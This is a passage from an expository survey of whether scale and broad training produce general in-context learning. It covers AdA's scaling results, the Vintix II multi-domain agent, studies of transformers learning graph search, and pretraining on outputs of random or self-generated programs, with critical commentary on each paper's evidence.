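The same project included one of the first scaling studies of in-context reinforcement learning. AdA's transformer ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and larger models scored higher on new tasks from the training distribution. The gains were greatest on the hardest tasks and when the agent had many trials. The paper describes a rough power law over two to three orders of magnitude, but this overstates the range, since 265 million is only about 44 times 6 million. The largest agent had 533 million parameters in total, which was large for reinforcement learning in 2023 but is small now.

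More tasks also helped. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million (4,000 landscapes with 50,000 combinations of goals and rules). This held at both model sizes tested, and the gain was bigger for the larger model. This fits the pattern in regression, where a larger transformer generally needed more training tasks before it stopped memorizing them.

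To separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of their complexity, they replaced the 4,000 landscapes with a single empty room and kept the same kinds of goals, rules and objects. To keep the number of tasks high, they added 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, for a total of 250 million tasks, slightly more than in the varied landscapes. In the empty room, scores rose with model size up to 42 million parameters and then fell, whereas in the varied landscapes they kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size in that comparison.

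If this result holds, larger models help only when the environments are complex enough, and adding tasks can't substitute for that complexity. However, the published settings list only one empty-room model above 42 million parameters, at 57 million, so the decline may rest on a single model. The two groups of agents also began by imitating different teachers. The empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations of agents, while the landscape teacher had learned from scratch. The team acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the environments.

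They also tested each group on new tasks from its own distribution, so the empty-room agents got worse at empty rooms and were not tested on hills. The result therefore concerns how model size and environments interact, and it provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar worlds. It counts against the narrower hope that larger models alone would be enough, but not against the scale reading.

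Task selection also mattered. Choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point in training worked much better than drawing them at random from the pool of 25 billion. Both methods used the same pool and differed only in how often each task appeared.

AdA's architecture and training method were just as important as its scale. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt, but adding attention over its past states recovered most of the transformer's performance. This agrees with the finding on scrambled digits that memory matters more than parameter count. Imitating a teacher for the first few billion steps also helped, even when the student was the same size as its teacher and the comparison counted the teacher's experience.

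### Ten domains in one agent

AdA's tasks all come from one simulator. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a single in-context agent, a transformer with 928 million parameters, on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, driving, heating systems and industrial control.

The transformer learns from demonstrations. For each training task, the researchers had a competent controller, the demonstrator, and recorded it with varying amounts of random noise added to its actions. The transformer reads a shuffled set of these records, each containing an observation, an action and a reward. It is also given a new observation and has to produce the action the demonstrator would take.

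Often there are several good actions, and their average may be a bad one. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but shouldn't aim for the middle. Vintix II therefore generates actions by flow matching. During training, it mixes the demonstrator's action a with random noise x₀ to get

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·a,

where t is between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction a − x₀ from the mixture. At run time it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it arrives at one definite action.

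Polubarov and colleagues tested their agent on 46 tasks kept out of training and on altered versions of 11 training tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the table, random actions score 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. "With demonstrations" means the agent first read up to 2,500 recorded steps of an expert doing the new task. Without demonstrations, it had only its own experience.

| Domain | What was new | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
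|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Higher setpoints than in training | all 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | Slightly different gravity or viscosity | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 0.9 to 1.0 | average 1.02 |
| CityLearn (energy storage) | Months of the year | all 0.8 | average 0.78 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather | −0.1 to 1.2, median 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
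| ControlGym (physical systems) | Systems and equations | 1.0, 1.0, −4.5 | average 1.00 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Manipulation tasks | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | Puzzles | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 |
| HumEnv (humanoid body) | Poses and movements | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Manipulation tasks | −1.3, −1.0, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 |

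The averages are interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of the runs and can therefore hide failures.

Vintix II handles new settings of a familiar task, such as different weather or another stretch of road, about as well as the demonstrator. When a new task requires a different skill, it often does little better than random actions and sometimes does worse. For example, it scored 1.0 at closing a door inward with two robot hands, which it had learned to do, but −1.3 at closing a door outward.

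Low scores don't always mean poor generalization, though. Without demonstrations, the agent also scored 0.4 or less on seven of the 12 HumEnv tasks it had trained on, including headstands and raising both arms, so the problem in that domain starts with learning the training tasks. In Kinetix, by contrast, the agent did fail to generalize, matching the demonstrator on 33 of the 42 training puzzles but on only one of the six new ones.

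Demonstrations made the biggest difference on Meta-World, where performance on three of the five new tasks rose to 0.9 or more. There the agent imitated a solution someone else had found. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the agent has limited ability to explore on its own. Their training objective may explain some of this, since it rewards the agent for copying an action that a demonstrator already knew to be good but doesn't directly reward trying an action to find out what happens. AdA, which trained on rewards from its own trials, did learn to experiment.

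It is hard to say how many of these failures more data would fix. Vintix II was trained on about 710 million recorded steps and has 928 million parameters. That is less than one step per parameter, while studies of language models recommend about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard the agent has seen very little data for its size, so its failures are weak evidence against the scale reading. With demonstrations, Vintix II scored 63 percentage points higher than the first Vintix on Meta-World's held-out tasks and 17 points higher on those of Bi-DexHands. But it had about three times as much data and a different training method, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

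One limit clearly comes from the architecture. Vintix II has a separate input and output network for each group of tasks that share an observation and action format. A fifth held-out task in Bi-DexHands, passing an object from one hand to the other, has a format that no training task shares, so the agent couldn't attempt it, and Polubarov and colleagues scored it as zero. More environments in the existing formats would not change that, but a common format for all tasks might, such as AdA's camera images and single set of controls.

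## Graph search: whether transformers learn to search and how far it extends

The experiments on AdA did not settle whether it compares plans before acting. Researchers have found a search procedure inside a transformer trained on a much simpler problem, finding a route through a graph. The networks studied are small and the problems all belong to one family, but the setting is simple enough to distinguish what a transformer could compute, what it learns to compute in training, and what extra computation at run time adds.

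### The next step on a route

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to take a shuffled list of one-way edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and name the next vertex on a path to the goal. Every problem has a new graph and its own goal, so the transformer can't succeed by memorizing routes.

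*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The edges are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, the start is 5 and the goal is 6. A solver that looks one step ahead from the start finds vertices 3 and 4 but can't tell which to choose. Looking two steps ahead, it finds that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 1, so it should choose 3.

This graph has a lookahead of 2, because a solver has to look two steps ahead to choose correctly. Saparov and colleagues define lookahead as

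L = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest wrong branch),

because a solver can also find the answer by ruling out the alternatives. A long path doesn't always need much lookahead. In a chain of 100 vertices with no branches, the lookahead is 1, since there is only one way to go. Lookahead matters for deployed systems too: Rameshkumar and colleagues found that the accuracy of 2025 reasoning models dropped abruptly once it was high enough.

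### Balanced training graphs

Saparov and colleagues first trained on random graphs of up to 41 vertices. Most of these had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occurred. The trained network was already inaccurate at a lookahead of 5, which the Bayesian account would predict for such rare cases.

They then built a "balanced" distribution, in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common. To make a graph, they laid out a correct path of the chosen length and added wrong branches at least as long. They also added other vertices and edges to remove clues that a network could exploit instead of searching. Without these additions, for example, the start would always be the only vertex with no incoming edge.

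A six-layer transformer trained on the balanced graphs was almost perfect on both those and the random graphs. It had the same architecture as the network trained on random graphs and saw the same number of examples, 883 million, so the difference came from the breadth of the training data, which had more varied lookahead, and from the removal of clues. Like the five hand-designed levels for reinforcement learning, this training set drew on people's knowledge of the problem.

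The same approach worked when the graph search was expressed in English, where each edge was a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and the task was to find the next step of a proof.

### How the network searches

To find out what the trained network computed, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered individual vertices in the input to see what information each important attention step used. For almost all the graphs they examined, the results fitted an algorithm they call path merging.

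1. The network keeps a set for every vertex, containing the vertices it can reach from there. At first, this covers only a step or so.
2. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of this set and adds everything that vertex can reach.
3. After enough layers, the sets show which neighbor of the start leads to the goal.

In the chain 1→2→3→…→9, the set of reachable vertices stored for vertex 1 initially extends only to 2. Merging it with the set for vertex 2 extends it to 3. Meanwhile, the set for vertex 3 has grown to reach 5, so the next merge extends vertex 1's set to 5, and the one after that extends it to 9. The reach can double with every layer, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The network can also work backward, storing the vertices that lead to each vertex.

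This is search in the sense used here, because the network works out where the possible moves lead and chooses one that reaches a goal supplied at run time. But it is not general learned search, because it works only on graphs and the network's fixed number of layers prevents it from spending longer on harder graphs.

Even a network that had learned a real search algorithm learned a version that stopped working just outside its training range. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. The architecture did not set this limit, because the network trained on lookaheads up to 20 also had six layers. Saparov and colleagues found that their networks did not always merge the largest sets available. A network that needs to reach only 12 steps can do so by merging smaller sets, so training does not push it to merge larger ones.

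### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random initializations for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned to search them fell almost to zero. The rest failed even on graphs from their own training distribution, so the failure was in training rather than generalization.

Making the model larger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. A design closer to that of current language models behaved the same way. Saparov and colleagues concluded that increasing model scale will not lead to robust search.

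That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The networks in the graph-size experiment had a hidden dimension of only 16. The model-size experiment also used small transformers and varied their width, whereas path merging depends mainly on depth. The paper acknowledges that search might emerge in much larger models, and suggests that a staged curriculum or a transformer that reuses its layers might help. Researchers have since tested both ideas on small models.

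### Shortcuts that take over the training signal

Sometimes training fails because an easier rule does almost as well as search. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* with path-star graphs, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central vertex. The network has to write out the path from the center to a given endpoint. Transformers and Mamba, a state space model, both failed even on graphs of the same size as those in training.

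The reason is that during next-token training, the network sees the correct earlier vertices while it learns to predict each one. After the first step, it can therefore find the next vertex by looking up a single edge. On a path with five vertices after the center, four are easy to predict, and only the first requires the network to work out which path leads to the goal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes how the easy lookups absorb nearly all the training signal, leaving one token per example from which the network can learn to choose the right path.

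A transformer can learn the task if training makes it predict several tokens at once, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). Because changing the training objective fixes the problem, this result favors the structural interpretation. Saparov and colleagues had avoided the problem by asking their models to predict only the next vertex.

Training on examples that are too hard for the network can also lead it to learn a shortcut. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task with two-way edges, where the network must determine for every pair of vertices whether a path connects them. The paper first works out how far apart two vertices can be for a simplified transformer to detect a path between them.

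Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever two vertices are joined or identical and a 0 everywhere else. In A^k, the entry for two vertices is positive exactly when they are at most k steps apart. An attention layer in this transformer can multiply three copies of its input together, two in computing the attention scores and one in applying them. The first layer can therefore produce A³ and the second A⁹. With L layers, the network can handle any graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected vertices, is at most 3^L. This limit is 27 steps for three layers and 81 for four.

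Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact for networks with no negative weights. In experiments without that restriction, two-layer networks were reliable only for vertices up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks only up to 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

But when they trained the standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices, it didn't learn this algorithm. It was nearly perfect on new random graphs, but of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, it got almost none entirely right. Connected vertices in those chains are at most nine steps apart, so two layers should have been enough.

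The network had learned to rely on how many neighbors each vertex has. In a random graph, two vertices with many neighbors usually belong to the same large connected part, so guessing that they are connected tends to be correct. The guess fails when the two vertices are in separate clusters in which every vertex has many neighbors.

Over-hard examples teach this shortcut because the correct algorithm is out of the network's reach on them. For instance, a two-layer network can't use that algorithm to link two connected vertices 12 steps apart, however well it is trained. It can reduce its loss on that pair only by guessing from the number of neighbors. Pairs that are not connected discourage the shortcut, because it wrongly links many of them. Whether the network learns the shortcut therefore depends on how common the over-hard pairs are.

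Removing the graphs with a diameter above 9 let the same two-layer transformer generalize to the separate chains and do better on separate clusters. Including a small share of overly hard graphs did no harm.

Broadening a training distribution beyond what a model can handle can therefore make the model less general. The wider set contained everything in the narrower one, yet training on it produced a network that failed on graphs well within its capacity. This is a problem for any version of the scale reading that relies on variety alone. A defender can answer that the model should grow too. The 3^L result suggests that this would take few extra layers, since each one triples the model's reach.

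However, Ye and colleagues also tried deeper networks on the original random graphs, and those failed too. Those graphs can't have been too hard, since a three-layer network can reach 27 steps and no graph with 20 vertices has a diameter above 19. Another of their results suggests that deeper networks may need harder graphs to learn the full algorithm. A one-layer network, which can reach three steps, failed to generalize to longer chains when its training graphs had diameters of at most 2. It did best when they went up to 3 and struggled when they went up to 4. Adding layers without changing the data may therefore not help.

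Limited depth also doesn't easily explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed to learn on larger graphs. Even if how far the networks can search only doubles with each layer, eight layers should be more than enough for a few dozen vertices. More likely, the algorithm is hard to find during training, as with the plateaus in image classification.

### Which graphs benefit from scale

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that larger models do better on some graphs. Unlike in the other experiments, each transformer learned a single fixed graph. It was trained on pairs of vertices, labeled by whether a path led from the first vertex to the second, and tested on pairs left out of training. The graph was never in the input, so the network had to store it in its weights.

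On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, with edges running only right and up, larger models generalized better and approached 100% accuracy. On ten separate chains of ten vertices, larger models did no better, and their test loss rose. Adding vertices helped far more, and accuracy was close to 100% when each of the ten chains had 20 or more.

On the grid, a path leads from one vertex to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so a network that has learned the coordinates can succeed by comparing them, without searching. Scale made this amortized solution easier to learn.

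Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are harder because no such simple set of coordinates exists for them, but this is true only of a single coordinate, and two are enough. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, place A, B and C at (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6), and D, E and F at (4,1), (5,2) and (6,3). The grid rule then gives the right answer for every pair, and the same method works for any number of chains. Since suitable coordinates exist for both grids and separate chains, their existence doesn't explain why training finds them in only one case.

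The number of useful examples may partly explain the difference between the grid and the chains. The 100-vertex grid has 2,925 ordered pairs connected by a path, while ten chains of ten vertices have 450 and ten chains of 20 have 1,900. Roy and Saparov also credit the improvement on longer chains to the extra connected pairs. The result therefore supports using more data rather than larger models, but it is weak evidence about whether a transformer can search a new graph given in the input.

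### Writing out the steps

A network can also write down intermediate steps and read them back, as language models do when they reason, which gives it more computation for longer problems without adding layers. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task where a transformer is given two separate chains and a starting vertex, and must find the last vertex of the chain containing the starting vertex. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in a single step for chains of every length. But one layer is enough if the transformer writes down each vertex it passes, because each step only requires finding the next edge.

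Whether training finds this method depends on the examples. Ran-Milo and colleagues analyzed reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. If enough training problems start near the end of the chain, the network learns to walk along it and can then solve problems that start farther from the end than any in training. As those easy problems become rare, learning becomes infeasible for long chains. The easy problems presumably help because an untrained network sometimes reaches the right answer by chance from a nearby start, which gives training something to reinforce.

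But following a chain involves no choices, whereas a search must choose between branches, remember which ones it has tried and turn back at dead ends. Depth-first search does this by moving to an unvisited neighbor whenever there is one and otherwise going back a step. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to continue such a search, given the graph and the list of vertices visited so far. Networks with only three layers could learn this at every graph size tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. Splitting each step into choosing a visited vertex and then choosing one of its unvisited neighbors didn't remove the difficulty either.

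A lack of layers is not the reason, since Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers can carry out depth-first search on any graph of a given size. The first layer records which vertex came before each entry in the input. In the second layer, one attention head scores unvisited neighbors and another gives a lower score to the previous vertex on the route, so the network goes back only when it has no unvisited neighbor to move to. With one layer, the product of heads, width and numerical precision would have to grow with the square of the number of vertices, whereas with two layers it grows only slightly faster than the number of vertices.

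With more layers, the network can look ahead before each move. For any k of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer network that checks whether a move leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. If the goal is farther away, the network falls back on ordinary depth-first search, which still finds the goal if there is a route but may explore many dead ends first.

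These constructions show what a transformer can represent. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer version, and they tested this on graphs with 16 vertices. All the training graphs had the same shape, a central vertex with eight dead ends and a short path leading to it, but their vertices were renamed at random. The network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions, which were taken from 300 random graphs.

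So a network can learn a general procedure from training graphs of a single shape, which is evidence against the idea that generality always requires broad training. But the researchers fixed the first layer and much of the second by hand, and the network learned only where its two heads should attend. Much of the generality was therefore built in, as with VSML. The test graphs also had the same number of vertices as the training graphs, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to larger ones.

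*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Tong Yang, Yu Huang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar result without showing the network any correct searches. The agent explores a hidden tree, seeing only the vertex it is on and whether that vertex is a dead end or the goal. It receives a reward only for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it repeats a move from the same vertex.

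They trained it in two stages, starting with trees one level deep, where it learned to turn back at a dead end and try a different branch. It then learned, on trees two levels deep, to go back further once it had tried every branch below a vertex. They prove that the resulting policy also works on deeper trees. Two levels are enough because deeper trees contain more vertices but no new kind of decision. The proof relies on a simplified transformer with most of its attention parameters fixed at zero.

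When some branches are more likely to contain the goal and later rewards count for less, the agent learns to try those branches first, which gives the shortest average search. This is a modest example of a learned heuristic guiding a search, because the heuristic is only the order in which to try branches.

### Running the same layer for longer

A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and users can run it for more repetitions than it had in training. This makes it possible to test whether extra computation produces better solutions, a test that path merging failed. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Huitao Yang, Jianhao Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on the connectivity task with three loops, on graphs made of 4-vertex chains. With six loops, it labeled every pair correctly in graphs made of 16-vertex chains. It missed connections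 when run with too few loops and reported connections that didn't exist when run with too many.

Their formula explains both kinds of error. The input is a matrix P that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbors, and after t loops the network's state is

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E),

where E is a matrix with the same value for every pair and γ is a number that training determines. Each loop cubes the power of P, so information spreads three times as far. But if γ is below 1, each loop also weakens the part of the state that depends on the graph. Eventually every pair looks the same, including pairs with no path between them.

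The table shows how fast this happens for γ = 0.999, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Loops | Power of P | Share of the graph-dependent part that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 99% |
| 6 | 729 | 69% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 34% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 4% |

Training makes γ slightly less than 1 because information has not finished spreading after three loops, and shrinking the unfinished part reduces the average error. The shrinkage barely matters at three loops, but it compounds over more loops. The training objective rewards the right answer after a fixed number of loops, which is not quite the same as rewarding a rule that works for any number.

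Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range that works, but it also makes training harder. From one starting point, networks trained with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those trained with six or eight barely improved. In a related test, the six-loop network succeeded when given ten times as much compute, but the eight-loop network still failed. Both succeeded with the smaller amount of compute when γ started closer to 1, although that starting point already included part of the answer.

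## Training on the output of random programs

In graph search, transformers generalized only after researchers chose the right training graphs. Under an extreme version of the scale reading, researchers could avoid that choice by training on every pattern a computer can produce. If the training distribution gives some weight to every such pattern, no computable test task lies wholly outside it. A failure would then have to come from the task being too rare in training, or from the network or how it learns.

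### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor for such a distribution in 1964. It relies on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Imagine writing a program for this machine by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, and every additional bit halves the probability. The probability that the machine's output begins with a sequence x is then

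M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The predicted probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x).

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 14-bit program prints these eight symbols and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out. Meta-training with log loss trains a model toward the same kind of Bayesian mixture, with programs as the tasks.

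If the sequence comes from an N-bit program that uses no randomness, and the predictor always guesses the likelier symbol, it makes at most N wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. Each wrong guess eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2^(−N), so it can halve at most N times. For sequences with some randomness, the squared errors of the predicted probabilities add up to at most N·ln 2 on average, where N is now the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence's probabilities.

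The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching to another universal machine changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines, but that number can be large. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large. So even when the training distribution covers everything, someone still has to decide which patterns count as simple.

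Young also points out that Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence and has no natural way to learn from a dataset. Joining the dataset into one long sequence can add information that the dataset doesn't contain, such as the order of the items. He proposes a predictor that weights all universal machines and updates the weights after each sequence. He proves that this is still a form of Solomonoff induction. In principle, data could then correct a poor choice of machine, but the method requires unlimited computing power.

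### Networks trained on random programs

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever. But data for training a network to approximate it is easy to generate. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, raise or lower the number stored there, loop, and print. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols and trained networks to predict the output. They proved that a network that learned such data perfectly would approach Solomonoff induction as these limits increased.

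Only about 1 in 5,000 random programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a researcher can favor programs with interesting output without losing universality, mainly by giving every program some chance of appearing. They found a sampling method that produced interesting outputs 137 times as often, but they trained the networks in their experiments on the original mix of programs.

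They also trained separate networks on two kinds of data for which success is easier to judge. In the first, each symbol is like the flip of a biased coin whose bias depends on the last few symbols, and the number of symbols that matter varies. The best possible predictor for these sequences is known. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. The second kind consists of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and each network learned all 15 at once. The largest transformer did best on these tasks by a clear margin.

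Larger networks did better on all three kinds of data. This supports the scale reading, but only over a small range of sizes, since the largest transformer had six layers and, by a rough count, a few million weights. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss on the program outputs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used the length of each program to calculate an upper limit on it. Every network beat this limit without seeing the programs. But the limit is loose, partly because it counts only one of the many programs that print each output. Beating it therefore doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

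They then tested the program-trained networks on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the biased coins. They take this as evidence that the networks had learned reusable patterns, though they describe the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks as small.

The clearest failure was on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th symbol, and their errors were often ten times as large as those of other architectures. This happened at every model size and on all three kinds of data, while LSTMs did best. The training distribution was otherwise universal, but it included no sequences longer than 256 symbols, and the networks' behavior beyond that length depended on their architecture. The transformers used a 2017 method of encoding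 positions, so newer designs may do better.

The network's depth is another possible limit. A program can run for up to 1,000 steps before it prints a symbol, and a network that imitated it step by step would need about as many layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that networks can sometimes find shortcuts that need far fewer layers, as the graph-searching transformers did when they doubled their reach with each layer. A network could also write out intermediate steps.

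### From random computation to real text

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, argues that a predictor can be trained before anyone knows what it will have to predict, even though the no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule this out. Under the theorem, no predictor beats any other on average across all possible tasks. Bloem answers that real data come from processes a computer could simulate, and that such data share patterns that arbitrary data lack. For instance, a character that is common at the start of a text is usually common at the end.

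Bloem used randomly initialized LSTMs in place of random programs. Each one turns noise into a partly predictable string, and another random LSTM can process that string to add more structure. He trained transformers on about 20 million such strings, then tested them on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript and Linux source code, without training them on any real data. The transformers had roughly 28 million to 430 million weights.

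Bloem's baseline was a Markov model, which counts how often each character follows the few before it in the same stretch of text. The transformers did substantially better than the baseline on the real data, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. But they failed to beat it on most of the artificial test sets. One of these sets repeats six random bits in reverse order, a pattern that a very short program can produce. Bloem concedes that a truly universal model would have no trouble with it and that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

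He also continued training one model on real data. Not counting the 20 million artificial sequences it was first trained on, it converged about a million training sequences sooner than the same model trained from scratch, but the two ended with a similar loss.

### A generator that looks for useful programs

Both projects drew their training data from a distribution that did not change as the network learned. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network to choose the programs. Both networks start with random weights, and each round of training has four steps.

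1. The generator proposes a batch of programs. The system adds some programs from earlier rounds and some slightly altered versions of them.
2. A simulated machine runs the programs, each of which prints a string of bytes.
3. The learner takes one training step on predicting those bytes.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to propose programs like the ones that scored well.

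The obvious reward would be how hard an output is to predict, but then the generator could score well by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead use

r = |∇L · P(θ_past − θ_now)|,

where ∇L is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, θ_now is the learner's current weights, θ_past is its weights from halfway back through training, and P scales each weight's change as the learner's optimizer does. The reward is high when an output would push the learner's weights along the line they have already been moving. Outputs that the learner has mastered produce almost no gradient, and random bytes push in unrelated directions, so both should earn little.

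The table shows the loss, in bits per byte, of groups of four one-million-parameter learners. None of them trained on real data. Assigning equal probability to every byte gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Test data | Fixed random programs | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
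| Photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The first and last columns differ greatly, although every program had some chance of appearing in both. Covering all computable patterns was therefore not enough, because the frequency of each pattern also mattered a great deal. Results with fixed random programs also improved much more slowly as compute increased. By round 512, the generator had produced programs that print Fibonacci and geometric sequences. No such programs appeared among 164 million drawn at random, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds.

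The middle column shows the results when Cowsik and colleagues gave each program's reward to another program at random, so the rewards no longer guided the generator toward useful ones. On everything except photographs, this version still achieved more than 70% of the full method's improvement over fixed random programs. Some of that may come from the archive of programs to alter. The archive keeps a balance of lengths and loop depths, which makes deeply nested loops more common regardless of the rewards. Finding programs at the edge of the learner's ability helps, but it accounts for less of the gain than the method's description suggests.

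### Scaling compared with ordinary pretraining

For larger learners, up to 24.4 million parameters, Cowsik and colleagues fitted the loss on each kind of real data to

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is training compute, E is the level at which the loss would eventually settle, and b is how fast it gets there. They compared their values of b with published ones for models trained directly on similar data.

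| Test data | b with self-play | b with ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Photographs, two byte orders | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

On web text, ten times the compute would remove about 25% of the remaining gap to E, compared with 10% to 20% in ordinary pretraining. This doesn't mean self-play predicts text better, because the exponent measures only progress toward E, which is higher for a model that has never seen real text. The million-parameter learners needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text, whereas large language models trained on text need less than 1. The fitted exponents also look fragile, since storing the same photographs in a different byte order changed b by more than a factor of two.

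Cowsik and colleagues explain the gap by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, occurs in many kinds of data. Contingent information, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of a country, has to come from the world. Self-play can teach only universal structure, so it could never teach a model French vocabulary. On this account, a model trained on even an unlimited supply of computable patterns would still have some error that ordinary data could remove but more compute could not.

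When real data are available, self-play mostly shortens training on them. A 24.4-million-parameter model that started from self-play converged after 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and after 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. As in Bloem's experiment, most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. These token counts also exclude the self-play itself.

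Narrower training can still work better on data that resembles the training data. On text and code, learners trained on random grammars, which resemble the nested structure of language, did better than learners trained by self-play, but they did much worse on images, music and audio.

The self-play learners also learned new tasks from examples in the input. When adding two numbers modulo 256, they began to get the lower four binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper four after about eight. They reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings and at looking up pairs they had seen earlier. Learners trained on fixed random programs showed little sign of learning from examples. However, the generator can produce any program and may have produced some that reverse or add, so it is hard to tell whether the self-play learners were learning new tasks or recognizing rare ones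 from training.

### How rare tasks can fail

Li and Teng worked out how far a task's weight can affect the errors of an imperfect network. Suppose a network's expected log loss, added up over a whole sequence, is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. On a task with weight w, they prove that its total expected squared error is at most

(e·ln 2/(e − 1)) · (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where the constant in front is about 1.1. The first term is the cost of working out which task the data come from, which even the ideal predictor has to pay. The second comes from the network's imperfection. The table gives the bound for η = 0.01.

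| Weight of the task | log₂(1/w) | η/w | Bound on total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 5 | 0.32 | 5.8 |
| 2^(−10) | 10 | 10.2 | 22 |
| 2^(−15) | 15 | 328 | 376 |
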